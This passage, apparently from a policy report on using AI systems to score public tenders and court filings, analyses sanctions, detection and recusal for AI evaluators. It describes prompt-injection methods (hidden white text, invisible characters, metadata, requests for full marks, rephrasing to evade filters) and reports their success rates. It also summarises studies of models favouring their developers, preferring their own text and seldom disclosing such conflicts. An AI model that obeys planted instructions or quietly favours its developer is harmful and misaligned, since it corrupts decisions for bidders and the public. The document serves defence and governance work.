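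Suppose the school roof contract would bring a firm €200,000 in profit, and the town detects half of all hidden instructions. If an instruction wins the contract 2 percent of the time, the attempt is worth €4,000 on average, so the sanction has to exceed €8,000 to deter the firm. If it works 16 percent of the time, the attempt is worth €32,000 and the sanction has to exceed €64,000. The required sanction rises quickly when the town detects fewer attempts.

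| Share of attempts detected | Sanction needed at 2% success | Sanction needed at 16% success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €8,000 | €64,000 |
| 10% | €40,000 | €320,000 |
| 2% | €200,000 | €1,600,000 |

The formula assumes the firm keeps its gain even if the town later detects the attempt. If the town always cancels the contract when it detects an attempt, and is equally likely to detect attempts that work and attempts that fail, the sanctions fall by half in the 50 percent row and barely change in the 2 percent row.

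Disqualification is also a sanction, and its size depends on the firm's chance of winning honestly. A firm with a one-in-three chance would lose about €67,000 in expected value, which is just enough to deter it even at a 16 percent success rate. A firm with a 1 percent chance would lose only €2,000. Disqualification therefore deters strong bidders more than weak ones, although the weak ones have more reason to cheat.

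The same calculation applies to the fine in Pará. Suppose a hidden instruction could win the whole claim and courts detect half of all attempts. A fine of 10 percent then costs an average of 5 percent of the claim, so it deters only if the instruction works less than 5 percent of the time. Even a fine at the legal maximum of 20 percent would no longer deter once the success rate passed 10 percent.

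That calculation treats the lawyer and the client as one person. If the lawyer receives only 30 percent of what the client wins, the 10 percent fine would deter her up to a success rate of about 17 percent. The same fine therefore deters more when it is imposed on the lawyer than on the client.

A lawyer can also lose her licence, which may be a far heavier penalty than any fine. In June 2026 the bar in the state of Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for hidden commands, before it had received the court's formal notice, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026). The suspension is not a finding of guilt, and the bar's council still had to approve it.

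A first attempt may cost less than these figures suggest. CIJMG says that a judge must give a warning before imposing the fine under article 77, and suggests first asking the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt. If a submitter can avoid the fine by admitting it then, a first attempt costs almost nothing. Elliott also got a warning first, and he kept hiding text. People who want to make a point or a joke may not consider the cost at all.

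### What changes when nobody takes a bribe

A bribe involves at least two people who know about it. The officer can refuse and report the offer, or confess years later in return for a lighter sentence. A person who hides text in a bid to manipulate an AI system needs no accomplice, so an investigator has nobody to persuade to testify against him.

Commands hidden in a document stay there for as long as the town keeps the original file. Sagin notes that Brazil's national court database already held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023, so a later search could find commands that everyone missed at the time. A firm that goes undetected today could still be punished in five years if somebody searches the files and the law still allows a penalty.

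The known cases probably make hidden instructions look easier to detect than they are. The submitters in Pará, Bahia and Connecticut all used white text, which anyone can reveal by copying it into another program. Lerer lists methods that are harder to spot, such as invisible characters and instructions in a file's metadata (stored details like its title and author). Nobody knows how many such attempts have gone unnoticed.

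Hidden text is also cheaper than a bribe. A 2 percent chance of a €200,000 profit is worth €4,000, so no sensible firm would pay a €5,000 bribe for it. A line of white text costs nothing, so the same poor odds are worth taking. The cost of a bribe and the difficulty of finding a corrupt official deter many people even without the threat of punishment. Hidden text involves neither obstacle, so deterrence depends almost entirely on the sanction. A firm can also put the same line in every bid it submits, without knowing which towns use AI.

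Finally, bribery law can punish both sides. An officer may turn down a bribe because she fears for her job, even if the briber does not fear punishment. Fining a bidder does not make a model less likely to follow the next hidden instruction, so the town itself has to make the model harder to fool. In the roof example, cutting the success rate from 16 to 8 percent would halve the necessary sanction to €32,000.

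### Whom sanctions can reach

Courts can only punish someone they can connect to the text. The Pará judge thought this was straightforward, because drafting a petition is a lawyer's job and the client had neither the technical knowledge nor access to the draft. The responsible person is harder to identify in a tender. A roofing firm may hire a consultant to write its bid and attach brochures from three suppliers, any of whom could have hidden something in their part. The firm can profit from a trick without asking how it was done if the town punishes only the consultant, but a rule that always punishes the firm will sometimes punish one that was itself deceived.

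For this reason, one of CIJMG's suggestions looks unwise. Its sample instruction for judges' AI tools has the model report any hidden prompt, which is sensible, but also draft a section that condemns the party and sets the fine at the legal maximum. The model would propose a punishment before anyone had asked who wrote the prompt. A judge could delete the section, but she would be starting from a draft that treated the party as guilty.

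The Brazilian fines and Spader's decision all depend on concealment, so a submitter can also avoid such rulings by hiding nothing. A bidder can pad his bid with visible phrases that models score highly and say he was only trying to write well. Heavy penalties for white text may push careful firms towards this method, which is harder to punish.

CONPEDI's volume argues that when a hidden command succeeds unnoticed, the court operating the AI has itself broken the rules of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which require judges to review AI output critically. This goes too far as a general rule, since a careful judge can still miss an argument that the AI left out of its summary. But a court or town that operates an AI has a much weaker excuse if it never checks files for hidden text, since copying and pasting the text takes seconds. Today, usually only the submitter pays a fine, even when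 the operator made the trick easy.

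## How often manipulated documents mislead official AI systems

The penalty needed to deter manipulation depends on how often it works, but a town also needs to know how many people will try it. The best count of attempts comes from job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ for text that software can read but a person cannot see, and found it in 2,030, or about 1 percent.

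More than 90 percent of the résumés with hidden text hid only facts or keywords, such as a list of programming languages or a certificate. Based on the shares that Zhang and colleagues report for their two sets of résumés, only about 140, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction. Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), nevertheless described the hidden text as instructions to the AI.

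Kingery also reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Their share of all résumés fell from about 1.5 to 1.0 percent over the same months. If both figures are right, the platform was handling roughly ten times as many résumés by the end. In a second set of résumés going back to 2019, the share stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and was back at 0.67 percent in late 2025. So applicants were hiding text before language models became common, probably to fool keyword searches.

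The 1 percent figure is uncertain. About one in seven of the tool's detections was a false alarm, such as decorative text or a leftover watermark. The researchers also checked 100 résumés that had passed two detection tools and found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in up to 3 percent of the résumés that passed. Some applicants may not have known about the text, because they used a template that already contained it.

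The study did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. The data did not include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to attack working systems because doing so might harm real applicants. A construction firm has more to gain from a public contract than most applicants have from one job, and more to lose if it is caught. The share of manipulated bids could therefore be higher or lower than 1 percent.

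### A test on municipal aid applications

The test closest to official work is a Spanish experiment with applications for public aid. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) built a prototype assistant for three real municipal schemes: housing support for young people, grants to help small businesses go digital, and emergency social aid. The assistant summarised each application, sent it to a department, checked the requirements and proposed a decision on eligibility. A human officer would then make the final decision, so the assistant was an assessor.

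The researchers started with applications that did not qualify and added manipulated text with one of six aims. They varied the style of the text, its place in the file, the defences and the model, which gave 3,000 tests. Another 1,000 tests used honest applications. The researchers used four small, cheap models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Google and Mistral.

They tried three defences, separately and together:

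- Datamarking inserts markers throughout the applicant's text so that the model can recognise it as untrusted.
- Delimiting fences off the applicant's text and tells the model that the town's instructions take priority.
- A screening filter looks for commands in the applicant's text before the model reads it.

Without any defence, 15.8 percent of attacks worked. Datamarking alone reduced this to 11.5 percent, delimiting to 10.8 percent and the filter to 5.3 percent. With all three, 2.3 percent of attacks worked.

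| Aim of the attack | No defence | Filter only | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the wrong place | 38% | 2% | 2% |
| Insert fraudulent payment or contact details | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| Reveal the office's internal rules | 17% | 5% | 0% |
| Put false information in the case summary | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Mark unmet requirements as met | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Have an ineligible applicant proposed for aid | 0% | 5% | 0% |

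Each figure in the table comes from 100 attempts, so differences of a few points, such as the rise from 0 to 5 percent in the last row, may be due to chance.

The attacks that worked most often were not the most harmful. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, successful misrouting averaged 1 because it mainly causes delay, while fraudulent payment details and leaked rules both scored 4. A town that looked only at the overall success rate could therefore put most of its effort into the least serious problem.

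Attempts at the most direct aim, getting a favourable proposal for someone who did not qualify, succeeded only 1 percent of the time across all the defences. Fixed criteria probably helped, since an applicant either meets a rule or doesn't. A model that scores the quality of a school roof bid out of 40 has no such rule to follow, so this result may not carry over to tenders.

Attacks written visibly in the application's free text worked 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.7 percent for attacks in hidden text and metadata. A check for white text would miss the visible attacks, although an officer who read the whole application might notice them.

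The prototype never handled real cases, and the researchers tested it on plain text instead of real PDF files, which can cause problems of their own. They also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real applicant could keep adjusting the text until something worked. Averaged over all defences, 15.1 percent of attacks succeeded against the most vulnerable of the four models and 1.9 percent against the most robust, so choosing a different model mattered about as much as adding all three defences.

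### What screening costs honest applicants

The researchers counted an honest application as correctly handled only if the assistant got the proposal, every criterion and every required document right. With no defence, it handled 80.5 percent correctly. The filter left that figure unchanged and delimiting lowered it to 78 percent. Datamarking cut it to 59 percent, with or without the other defences, because the markers made the text harder for the models to read.

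How much this matters depends on how many applications are manipulated. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications and 1 percent of them contain an attack, as a rough guess from the résumé study. The experiment's rates would then give these results:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Honest applications with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1,930 |
| Filter only | 5 | 1,930 |
| All three | 2 | 4,060 |

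Using all three defences instead of the filter alone would stop three more attacks but cause errors in about 2,130 more honest applications. That looks like a poor choice for an office that handles emergency aid, even though an officer may catch many of the errors and one successful payment fraud could cost more than dozens of wrongly ticked boxes. A safer way to protect payments would be to take bank details straight from the official form, without passing them through the model.

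The filter seems to offer the best trade-off of the three, but it was simple and was tested against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested filtering on artificial résumés, including some from a simulated attacker who rephrased his instructions to avoid the filter. With a full set of filters, 16.7 percent of attacks still succeeded, while a design that separated the applicant's text from the system's instructions stopped all of them.

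Filters that look for commands do even worse when the text applicants hide contains facts instead. Zhang and colleagues ran three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged almost every résumé, so a town using it would have to read nearly all of them by hand.

Tools that compare what a person sees on the page with what software extracts from the file worked better. The cheaper tool cost about $0.0001 per résumé, and 86 percent of its detections were correct. The more expensive one cost $0.0134 and was right 93 percent of the time, but it often failed on documents longer than about 20 pages, so a town would have to split an eighty-page bid into parts. With either tool, somebody should look at the file before accusing a bidder, because some of the bidders flagged will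 have done nothing wrong.

### The provenance gap

In the Spanish experiment, the defences barely reduced false summaries. For example, someone applying to an aid scheme with a €20,000 income limit might declare €26,000 on the official form but attach a letter that gives €18,000. The assistant then puts the lower figure in its summary. The letter contains no command, so the filter does not flag it. Datamarking shows the model that the letter is untrusted, but does not make the model use the figure on the form.

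Cisneros-González and colleagues use the term "provenance gap" for the system's failure to check whether a value in its output came from an official field or from text the applicant planted. When the planted text told the assistant to alter the record, the attempt usually failed or the summary pointed out the discrepancy. A plausible number misled the assistant more easily. With all three defences in place, 14 of 600 attacks still worked, and in 12 of those 14 the assistant produced a false summary or marked an unmet requirement as met.

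The researchers present the gap as a hypothesis because it rests mainly on about 30 successful attacks on summaries. A language model judged which attacks had succeeded, and a manual check showed that it had counted some summaries that were faithful to the record as successful attacks. The true success rate for false summaries is probably somewhat lower than the table shows.

As one remedy, the researchers propose software that compares every number in the summary with the official fields and rejects any that conflict, but they did not test it. This should work well for a declared income but less well for the school roof, because the bidder wrote the whole bid and there may be no official field to compare it with. To check a firm's claim that it has fitted twelve school roofs, the town would need to consult a register of past contracts or phone the schools.

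### Exam essays and scientific papers

A bidder mostly wants a higher score, which the Spanish experiment did not measure. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mark 100 essays by Estonian ninth-graders from a trial of the national exam. They then added an instruction to each essay asking for top marks and had the model mark it again. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and the largest gain was 16.

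GPT-4.1's marks normally differed from the average of two human markers by about 3 points, so the instruction's effect was twice the model's ordinary error. In the school roof tender, a proportional gain would add about 9.5 points to a quality score out of 40, just enough for a firm with 29 points to overtake a rival with 38 on quality. But the researchers used no protection, tested only one model, which dates from April 2025, and thought a human marker would probably notice the added text.

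Newer models vary widely in how easily hidden instructions in scientific papers sway them. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, with and without a hidden instruction to be positive. Among the papers each model scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash raised roughly two-thirds to 8 or above when the instruction was added, while GPT-5.4 raised 1.8 percent. GPT-5.4 is a harsher reviewer, so its papers may have needed larger increases to reach 8, but it raised the score at all in only 9.5 percent of cases.

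The result can depend on the documents and the language of the hidden text, as well as the model. Given the same instruction, GPT-4o mini raised its score to 8 or above for 94 percent of the low-scoring papers from one conference, but for only 26 percent of those from another. *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss, 2025) found that hidden English text changed the outcome for 99.6 percent of papers when a small, older model reviewed them, while Arabic text hardly affected the average score. A town should therefore test a model on the kind of documents it handles and in its own language.

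A low success rate for one attack does not prove that a model is safe. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers and found that some hidden instructions had only minor effects, while others clearly shifted its ratings.

### The strongest models of late 2026

The strongest models resist planted instructions much better, though not completely. In OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time when they came directly from the user, but 3.77 percent of the time when they were in material the model was processing, as a bidder's would be, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol had resisted 97.13 percent of such indirect attacks, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on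 Indirect Injection Defense*. If the other 2.87 percent succeeded and each attempt were independent, a firm that tried this in 24 tenders would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Results for the same model also differ between tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 worked in 129 web-browsing scenarios, while 2.0 percent worked after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, gives attacks through documents, emails and web pages a success rate of 4.8 percent against Opus 5 and 8.5 percent against GPT-6 Astra.

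Some of the protection comes from software around the model. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5 percent of attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and in 0.5 percent with them. A town that builds its own scoring system on a strong model should check whether the system includes those safeguards.

A town that chooses its model mainly on price may get much less protection against attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of AI agents from several model families, judged 19.6 percent of attacks successful on average. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3.2 percent because a spending limit cut its runs short, so a low rate can reflect unfinished work rather than resistance to attacks.

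These agent tests are also an imperfect guide to how models would score bids. The Gray Swan competition tests whether attackers can get an agent to take irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data or making unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Giving a roofing bid 38 points instead of 29 looks much less dangerous than these actions, so a model that has learned to refuse suspicious actions might still do it. The peer-review tests are closer to the town's problem, but they covered only models released by May 2026.

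In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that only software could read. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. The extra problem was harmless, and they might have refused a request to change a score. But a town can't assume that a model that notices hidden text will also ignore it.

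### False facts and open persuasion

A model that never follows planted instructions could still award a contract to the wrong firm, because a bid can mislead it in other ways. *When AI reviews science* (2026) distinguishes hidden instructions from tricks in a paper's visible text, such as unsupported conclusions or excessive keywords and compliments. The same distinction applies to bids.

| What the bidder adds | Example in the school roof tender | What could catch it |
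|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the AI | A request for full marks | A filter for commands, or an officer who reads the whole bid |
| Hidden facts | A list of certificates in white text | A comparison of the visible page with the extracted text |
| False facts in plain sight | Twelve school roofs that the firm never fitted | Public registers, former clients or a site visit |
| Open persuasion | Confident promises of quality with little behind them | Criteria that require evidence, and someone who checks it |

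Open persuasion is the hardest of these to deal with because much of it is legitimate. Karjus and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the twelfth-grade exam, using the task and guidance based on the public marking criteria. GPT-4.1 then gave 19 of them the full 27 points, compared with an average of 18.2 for the students' essays. No human marked the AI-written essays, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from better writing and how much from the model's bias towards its own style.

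The AI-written essays contained no instructions to the marker, but they outscored the students' work by more than the 6.43 points gained by adding an instruction in the ninth-grade test. The comparison is rough because the two exams differ and the students had to write without AI. A roofing firm and its rivals could similarly ask a chatbot to write their bids to the town's published criteria, which would not be cheating unless the tender forbade it. If all three bids then scored 39 or 40 for quality, the price would decide the contract, and the town would learn very little about which firm would build the better roof.

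## Recusal and rules on private contact

If a firm writes its bid with the same model that scores it, a losing rival may reasonably doubt that the scoring was fair. Human officials usually settle such doubts by recusing themselves.

### How recusal works for people

Under section 455 of title 28 of the US Code, a federal judge must withdraw from any case in which her "impartiality might reasonably be questioned", so nobody has to prove that she is biased. According to the text in Court Appointed Neutrals' *Disqualification of justice, judge, or magistrate judge*, she must also withdraw if she has a personal bias about a party or personal knowledge of disputed facts. The parties could not test that knowledge in court.

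A financial interest in a party also disqualifies a judge. Any ownership counts, with a few exceptions such as shares held through a mutual fund she doesn't manage (PolicyRisk, *Title 28, §455*). If she discovers the interest only after spending a lot of time on the case, she can sell it and stay on, unless the outcome could substantially affect the interest's value (FindLaw, *28 U.S.C. § 455*). Once she has disclosed the reason on the record, the parties can waive an objection that rests only on appearances, but not one based on a specific ground such as share ownership.

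Article 24 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive has a similar rule for tenders. It covers any financial, economic or other personal interest that might seem to compromise the impartiality of staff who can influence the outcome. In the school roof tender, an officer whose brother works for a bidder would disclose it, and a colleague with no ties to the firm would score the bids.

### What could count as an AI system's interest

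The owners, partners and customers of a language model's developer may create a conflict of interest, even though the model itself has no relatives or shares. Suppose AKSHI used Diella, which runs on OpenAI models, to score bids for government cloud services, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, were bidding. If a bidder owned part of a human evaluator's employer, the evaluator would almost certainly have to step aside.

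Customers are a harder case. A roofing firm that pays €20 a month for a chatbot is the developer's customer, and its rivals probably are too. If every such tie counted, no popular model could score any tender. The mutual-fund exception for judges deals with a similar problem by excluding ties too weak to influence them. A rule for AI officials could likewise count only customers that provide a substantial share of the developer's revenue or resell its models.

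Some evidence suggests that models favour their developers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models then rated how favourable each answer was. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 is the theoretical maximum, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. For each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest and most capable model showed the least, though it may also have been better at detecting that it was being tested.

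The models that rated the answers did not favour their own companies, but they weren't told which company's model had written each answer. A bid normally has the firm's name on it. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that could see names. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, were given files with four answers to each question, all written by one model but labelled as the work of four different models. A fair grader would therefore choose each label 25 percent of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases and the one labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26 percent. Codex treated those two labels equally on the proofs but favoured GPT-4o on general questions.

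When the researchers asked the agents to load only what they needed for a fair assessment, the bias disappeared in Claude Code but not in Codex. It disappeared in both when the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers. The town should therefore remove firms' names before the model reads the bids, instead of asking it to ignore them.

Removing bidders' names also helps with a problem similar to a judge's personal knowledge of the facts. A model may have read about a large contractor during training, and rival bidders can't see or answer that material. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that a source's identity affected what AI agents selected, even among items that met the same requirements. But in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models' strong preference for known brands disappeared as soon as the products differed in quality, so the bias should matter mainly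 in close contests. It may be hard to remove completely, because a bidder's list of past projects can reveal its identity.

Removing names doesn't fix a biased technical specification, because the bias is in the requirements the model writes. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that seven models favoured Google and Amazon services when writing code, and sometimes replaced the provider in a user's existing code without being asked. An AI official with the same bias could write requirements for a cloud tender that favour one supplier before anyone bids.

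### Models that prefer text written by models

A model can also have a bias unrelated to its developer's business. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave models two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and the other by a model, and asked them to choose as if they were two different products. In the version published in *PNAS* in 2025, five models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time.

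The models in that experiment are old, but *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in 2026 models, on a task much closer to a tender. For each of eight research projects, a human expert and three AI models each wrote a one-page proposal. Four human reviewers gave both kinds of proposal about 3.5 out of 5 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written proposals 4.47 and the human ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47.

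On the town's 40-point quality scale, the same proportional gap would be about nine points. The sample is small, with eight human proposals, and the human reviewers often disagreed. But the two AI reviewers preferred the AI-written proposals in all eight projects. The gap was widest for clarity and resource planning, and a little over half as wide for feasibility and choice of methods, so criteria that focus on substance might reduce it. Hiding who wrote a proposal would not reduce it, because both models could tell whether a human or an AI wrote each of the 32 proposals.

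Some funders already use models to sort proposals. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the Spanish foundation La Caixa sends the proposals with the lowest AI scores to human experts for a quick review. It rejects a proposal at that stage only if the model and two experts all rate it as weak. This gives good human-written proposals a second chance, but it doesn't catch weak AI-written ones that the model overrates.

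AI systems can also be biased by what applicants say about AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), most of the models that screened job candidates marked down those who expressed professional scepticism about AI and stressed human oversight. A roofing firm might likewise lose points for promising to have people check its AI-generated plans.

Recusal works badly against a bias that most models share. If the town replaces its model with one from another developer, the new model will probably favor AI-written bids too. The town would have to have people score the bids for quality, or at least score a sample to measure the bias.

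### When a bidder writes with the evaluator's own model

The evidence that models prefer their own text in particular is weaker. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data behind the *PNAS* paper to test whether each model favoured its own descriptions beyond the general preference for AI text. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and the data make an advantage above about 4 points unlikely. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public.

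Hiring experiments have found larger effects. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés and then judge them. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the evaluator's own model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. But this gap includes the models' general preference for AI-written text. When the models compared their own résumés with another model's, DeepSeek-V3 usually still preferred its own, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference.

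Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, compared models directly by having eleven write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those score the letters together with the CVs on a ten-point scale. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest self-preference, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed practically none. Which model wrote a letter could matter more than whether the same model scored it. In the worst pairing, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because they had used a small, free model and the weaker candidates had used a better one.

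Suppose one roofing firm writes its bid without AI, another uses a leading chatbot, and a third uses the same model the town uses to score bids. If these results carried over, the first firm would start about nine points behind, while the third would gain about one point over the second. One point out of 40 can decide a close tender, and the standard precautions do little to remove this advantage. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the models' names barely changed their self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists when models score against fixed criteria.

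It makes more sense for the town to measure self-preference before the tender and choose a model with very little of it than to disqualify its model whenever a bidder has used it. The town usually can't tell which tool a bidder used. If it relied on bidders to declare their tools, a firm that expected a low score could use the town's model to force a change of evaluator.

### Why the system can't decide on its own recusal

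A judge usually makes the first decision about her own recusal. She knows what shares she owns, and if she hides them, she could be taken off the case or lose her reputation. A model may have no information about who has invested in its developer since its training ended, and it has no reputation of its own to lose.

Models also often fail to disclose their biases. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues had a user ask for research to help him choose between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Most of the models mentioned a possible bias in under 1 percent of cases. Claude Fable 5 was the exception, but it disclosed a conflict of interest in only a little over half of the cases where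 the offer came from Anthropic, which is not often enough to be a reliable safeguard. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their developer in this experiment. The researchers had developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

Even a clear procedure may not help if the model applies it to itself. The same researchers asked GPT-5.5 to pick one of two leisure activities at random, using a clock reading. It often decided what the number meant only after seeing it, and favoured activities it had rated highly. A model deciding whether its link to a bidder is "substantial" could adjust the threshold in the same way.

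### Triggers that other people check

The operator can instead write down in advance what disqualifies the model and give the check to someone else.

| Trigger | Who checks it | What replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, its owner or a large investor is a bidder or subcontractor | The procurement office, using company registers, before scoring starts | People, or a model from an unconnected developer |
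| A bidder resells the developer's models or provides much of its revenue | Bidders declare the link, and rivals can challenge it | People, or a model from an unconnected developer |
| The contract is for something the developer sells | The procurement office, before anyone drafts the specification | People, for both the specification and the scores |
| The model favours particular firms in a test | An outside auditor, before the tender opens | A model that passes the test, or people |

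The test in the last row, in which an auditor swaps the firm's name on a bid, needs many runs because scores vary from run to run. If they normally vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the auditor runs the bid 100 times under each name, a difference of more than about 0.6 points between the averages is unlikely to be chance. The town should decide how large a difference it will accept before it sees the result, or it will be tempted to excuse a model it has already paid for.

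The rules on waivers could also carry over. All bidders might accept a model despite a minor link, such as a small investment in its developer by one bidder's parent company, if the town disclosed the link first. They should not be able to waive recusal when the developer itself is bidding, because small firms may be afraid to object to a large one.

Strict recusal triggers would sometimes exclude nearly every strong model. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, while Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. If all three bid for a cloud contract, the town could not use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to score the bids. Under the courts' "rule of necessity", which the Federal Judicial Center covers in its guide to disqualification, a judge may hear a case when every possible replacement would have the same conflict. A town does not need that exception, because its officers can score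 the bids themselves.

The replacement must also be a different model. Two products with different names may run on the same model, so the town has to ask each supplier which model its product uses. A smaller or newer model from the same developer isn't fully independent either. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare answers, with no model judging its own text. Each family's answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Changing developers removes the business link but not every bias, because models from different developers can also share errors.

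The disqualified system should not choose its replacement either. In *DecisionBench* (2026), several AI agents that could pass work to other models chose models from their own developer 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. Anthropic's agents showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's models less often than chance would predict.

### Rules on private contact

Rules against ex parte contact (secret communication with a decision-maker) may suit AI officials better than recusal does. They don't depend on the decision-maker's motives, so the Connecticut judge could compare hidden text to contact with a juror without attributing motives to the software. A town can also enforce such rules more strictly on software than on people, because it can start each bid with a model that has no memory of earlier conversations, while an officer can't forget what a bidder told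 her over lunch.

The town would first need a single official channel: the model should read only the files that firms uploaded to the tender portal before the deadline. Web search should be off during scoring, because a bidder could change its website after the deadline and its rivals would never know what the model had read there. Diella is also a public chatbot, so if it scored tenders, any bidder could talk to it in private. The scoring would have to run on a separate copy that shares no memory with the chatbot.

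The same rule must also apply to people who review bids. An officer who pastes a bid into her own chatbot account opens a second channel, with a model and instructions that nobody else can see. Liu and colleagues note that research funders already impose similar restrictions. The US National Science Foundation bars reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it has not approved, and the National Institutes of Health prohibits its reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques.

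Rivals should also be able to see everything the model read, but only after the bidding deadline, because firms could otherwise copy one another's prices. EU rules require a pause of at least ten days between announcing a winner and signing most larger contracts. During that pause, the town could release the bids as the exact text its software extracted for the model, including anything hidden in the original files. Firms will want to protect trade secrets, so an independent reviewer may have to read the parts that rivals can't.

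Private access to the scorer during a tender is harder to prevent. The town can stop bidders from using its own system, but if it runs on a commercial model, any firm can buy access to the same model and test drafts of its bid. Suppose a firm writes 20 versions that offer the same roof in different words, and their quality scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best version will score almost 4 points above the average.

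Rehearsal works less well if the firm doesn't know the town's instructions to the model. The town could publish the criteria at the start, as it must anyway, and the instructions only after the deadline. That protects the first tender, but if the town reuses the instructions, every later bidder can rehearse with them. Those bidders would at least be on equal terms, whereas keeping the instructions secret permanently would favor any firm with a contact in the IT office.

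The developer's support staff may have access to the system too. If an engineer has to fix a fault while a tender is open, the town should record what the engineer changed and tell all the bidders, just as it would publish its answer to a bidder's question.

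## Audit trails

A full record of an AI official's work helps prevent corruption only if somebody examines it and can act on what they find. Governments have long audited human officials, and researchers have measured the effect in Indonesia, Brazil and India.

### Why audits work on people

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface their dirt roads in 2003 and 2004 with money from a national programme. He picked some at random and had them told, before construction began, that government auditors would inspect their project. The other villages had the usual audit risk of about 4 percent.

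After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to estimate how much material had been used, and checked local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimates with the villages' accounts. On average, 24 percent of the reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit cut the missing share by about 8 percentage points. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting, so much of the deterrent was probably shame.

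Almost 20 percent of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which would not have proved theft in court. Officials in these villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives. Similarly, if a town audits only its model's scores, a dishonest official might manipulate the technical specification instead.

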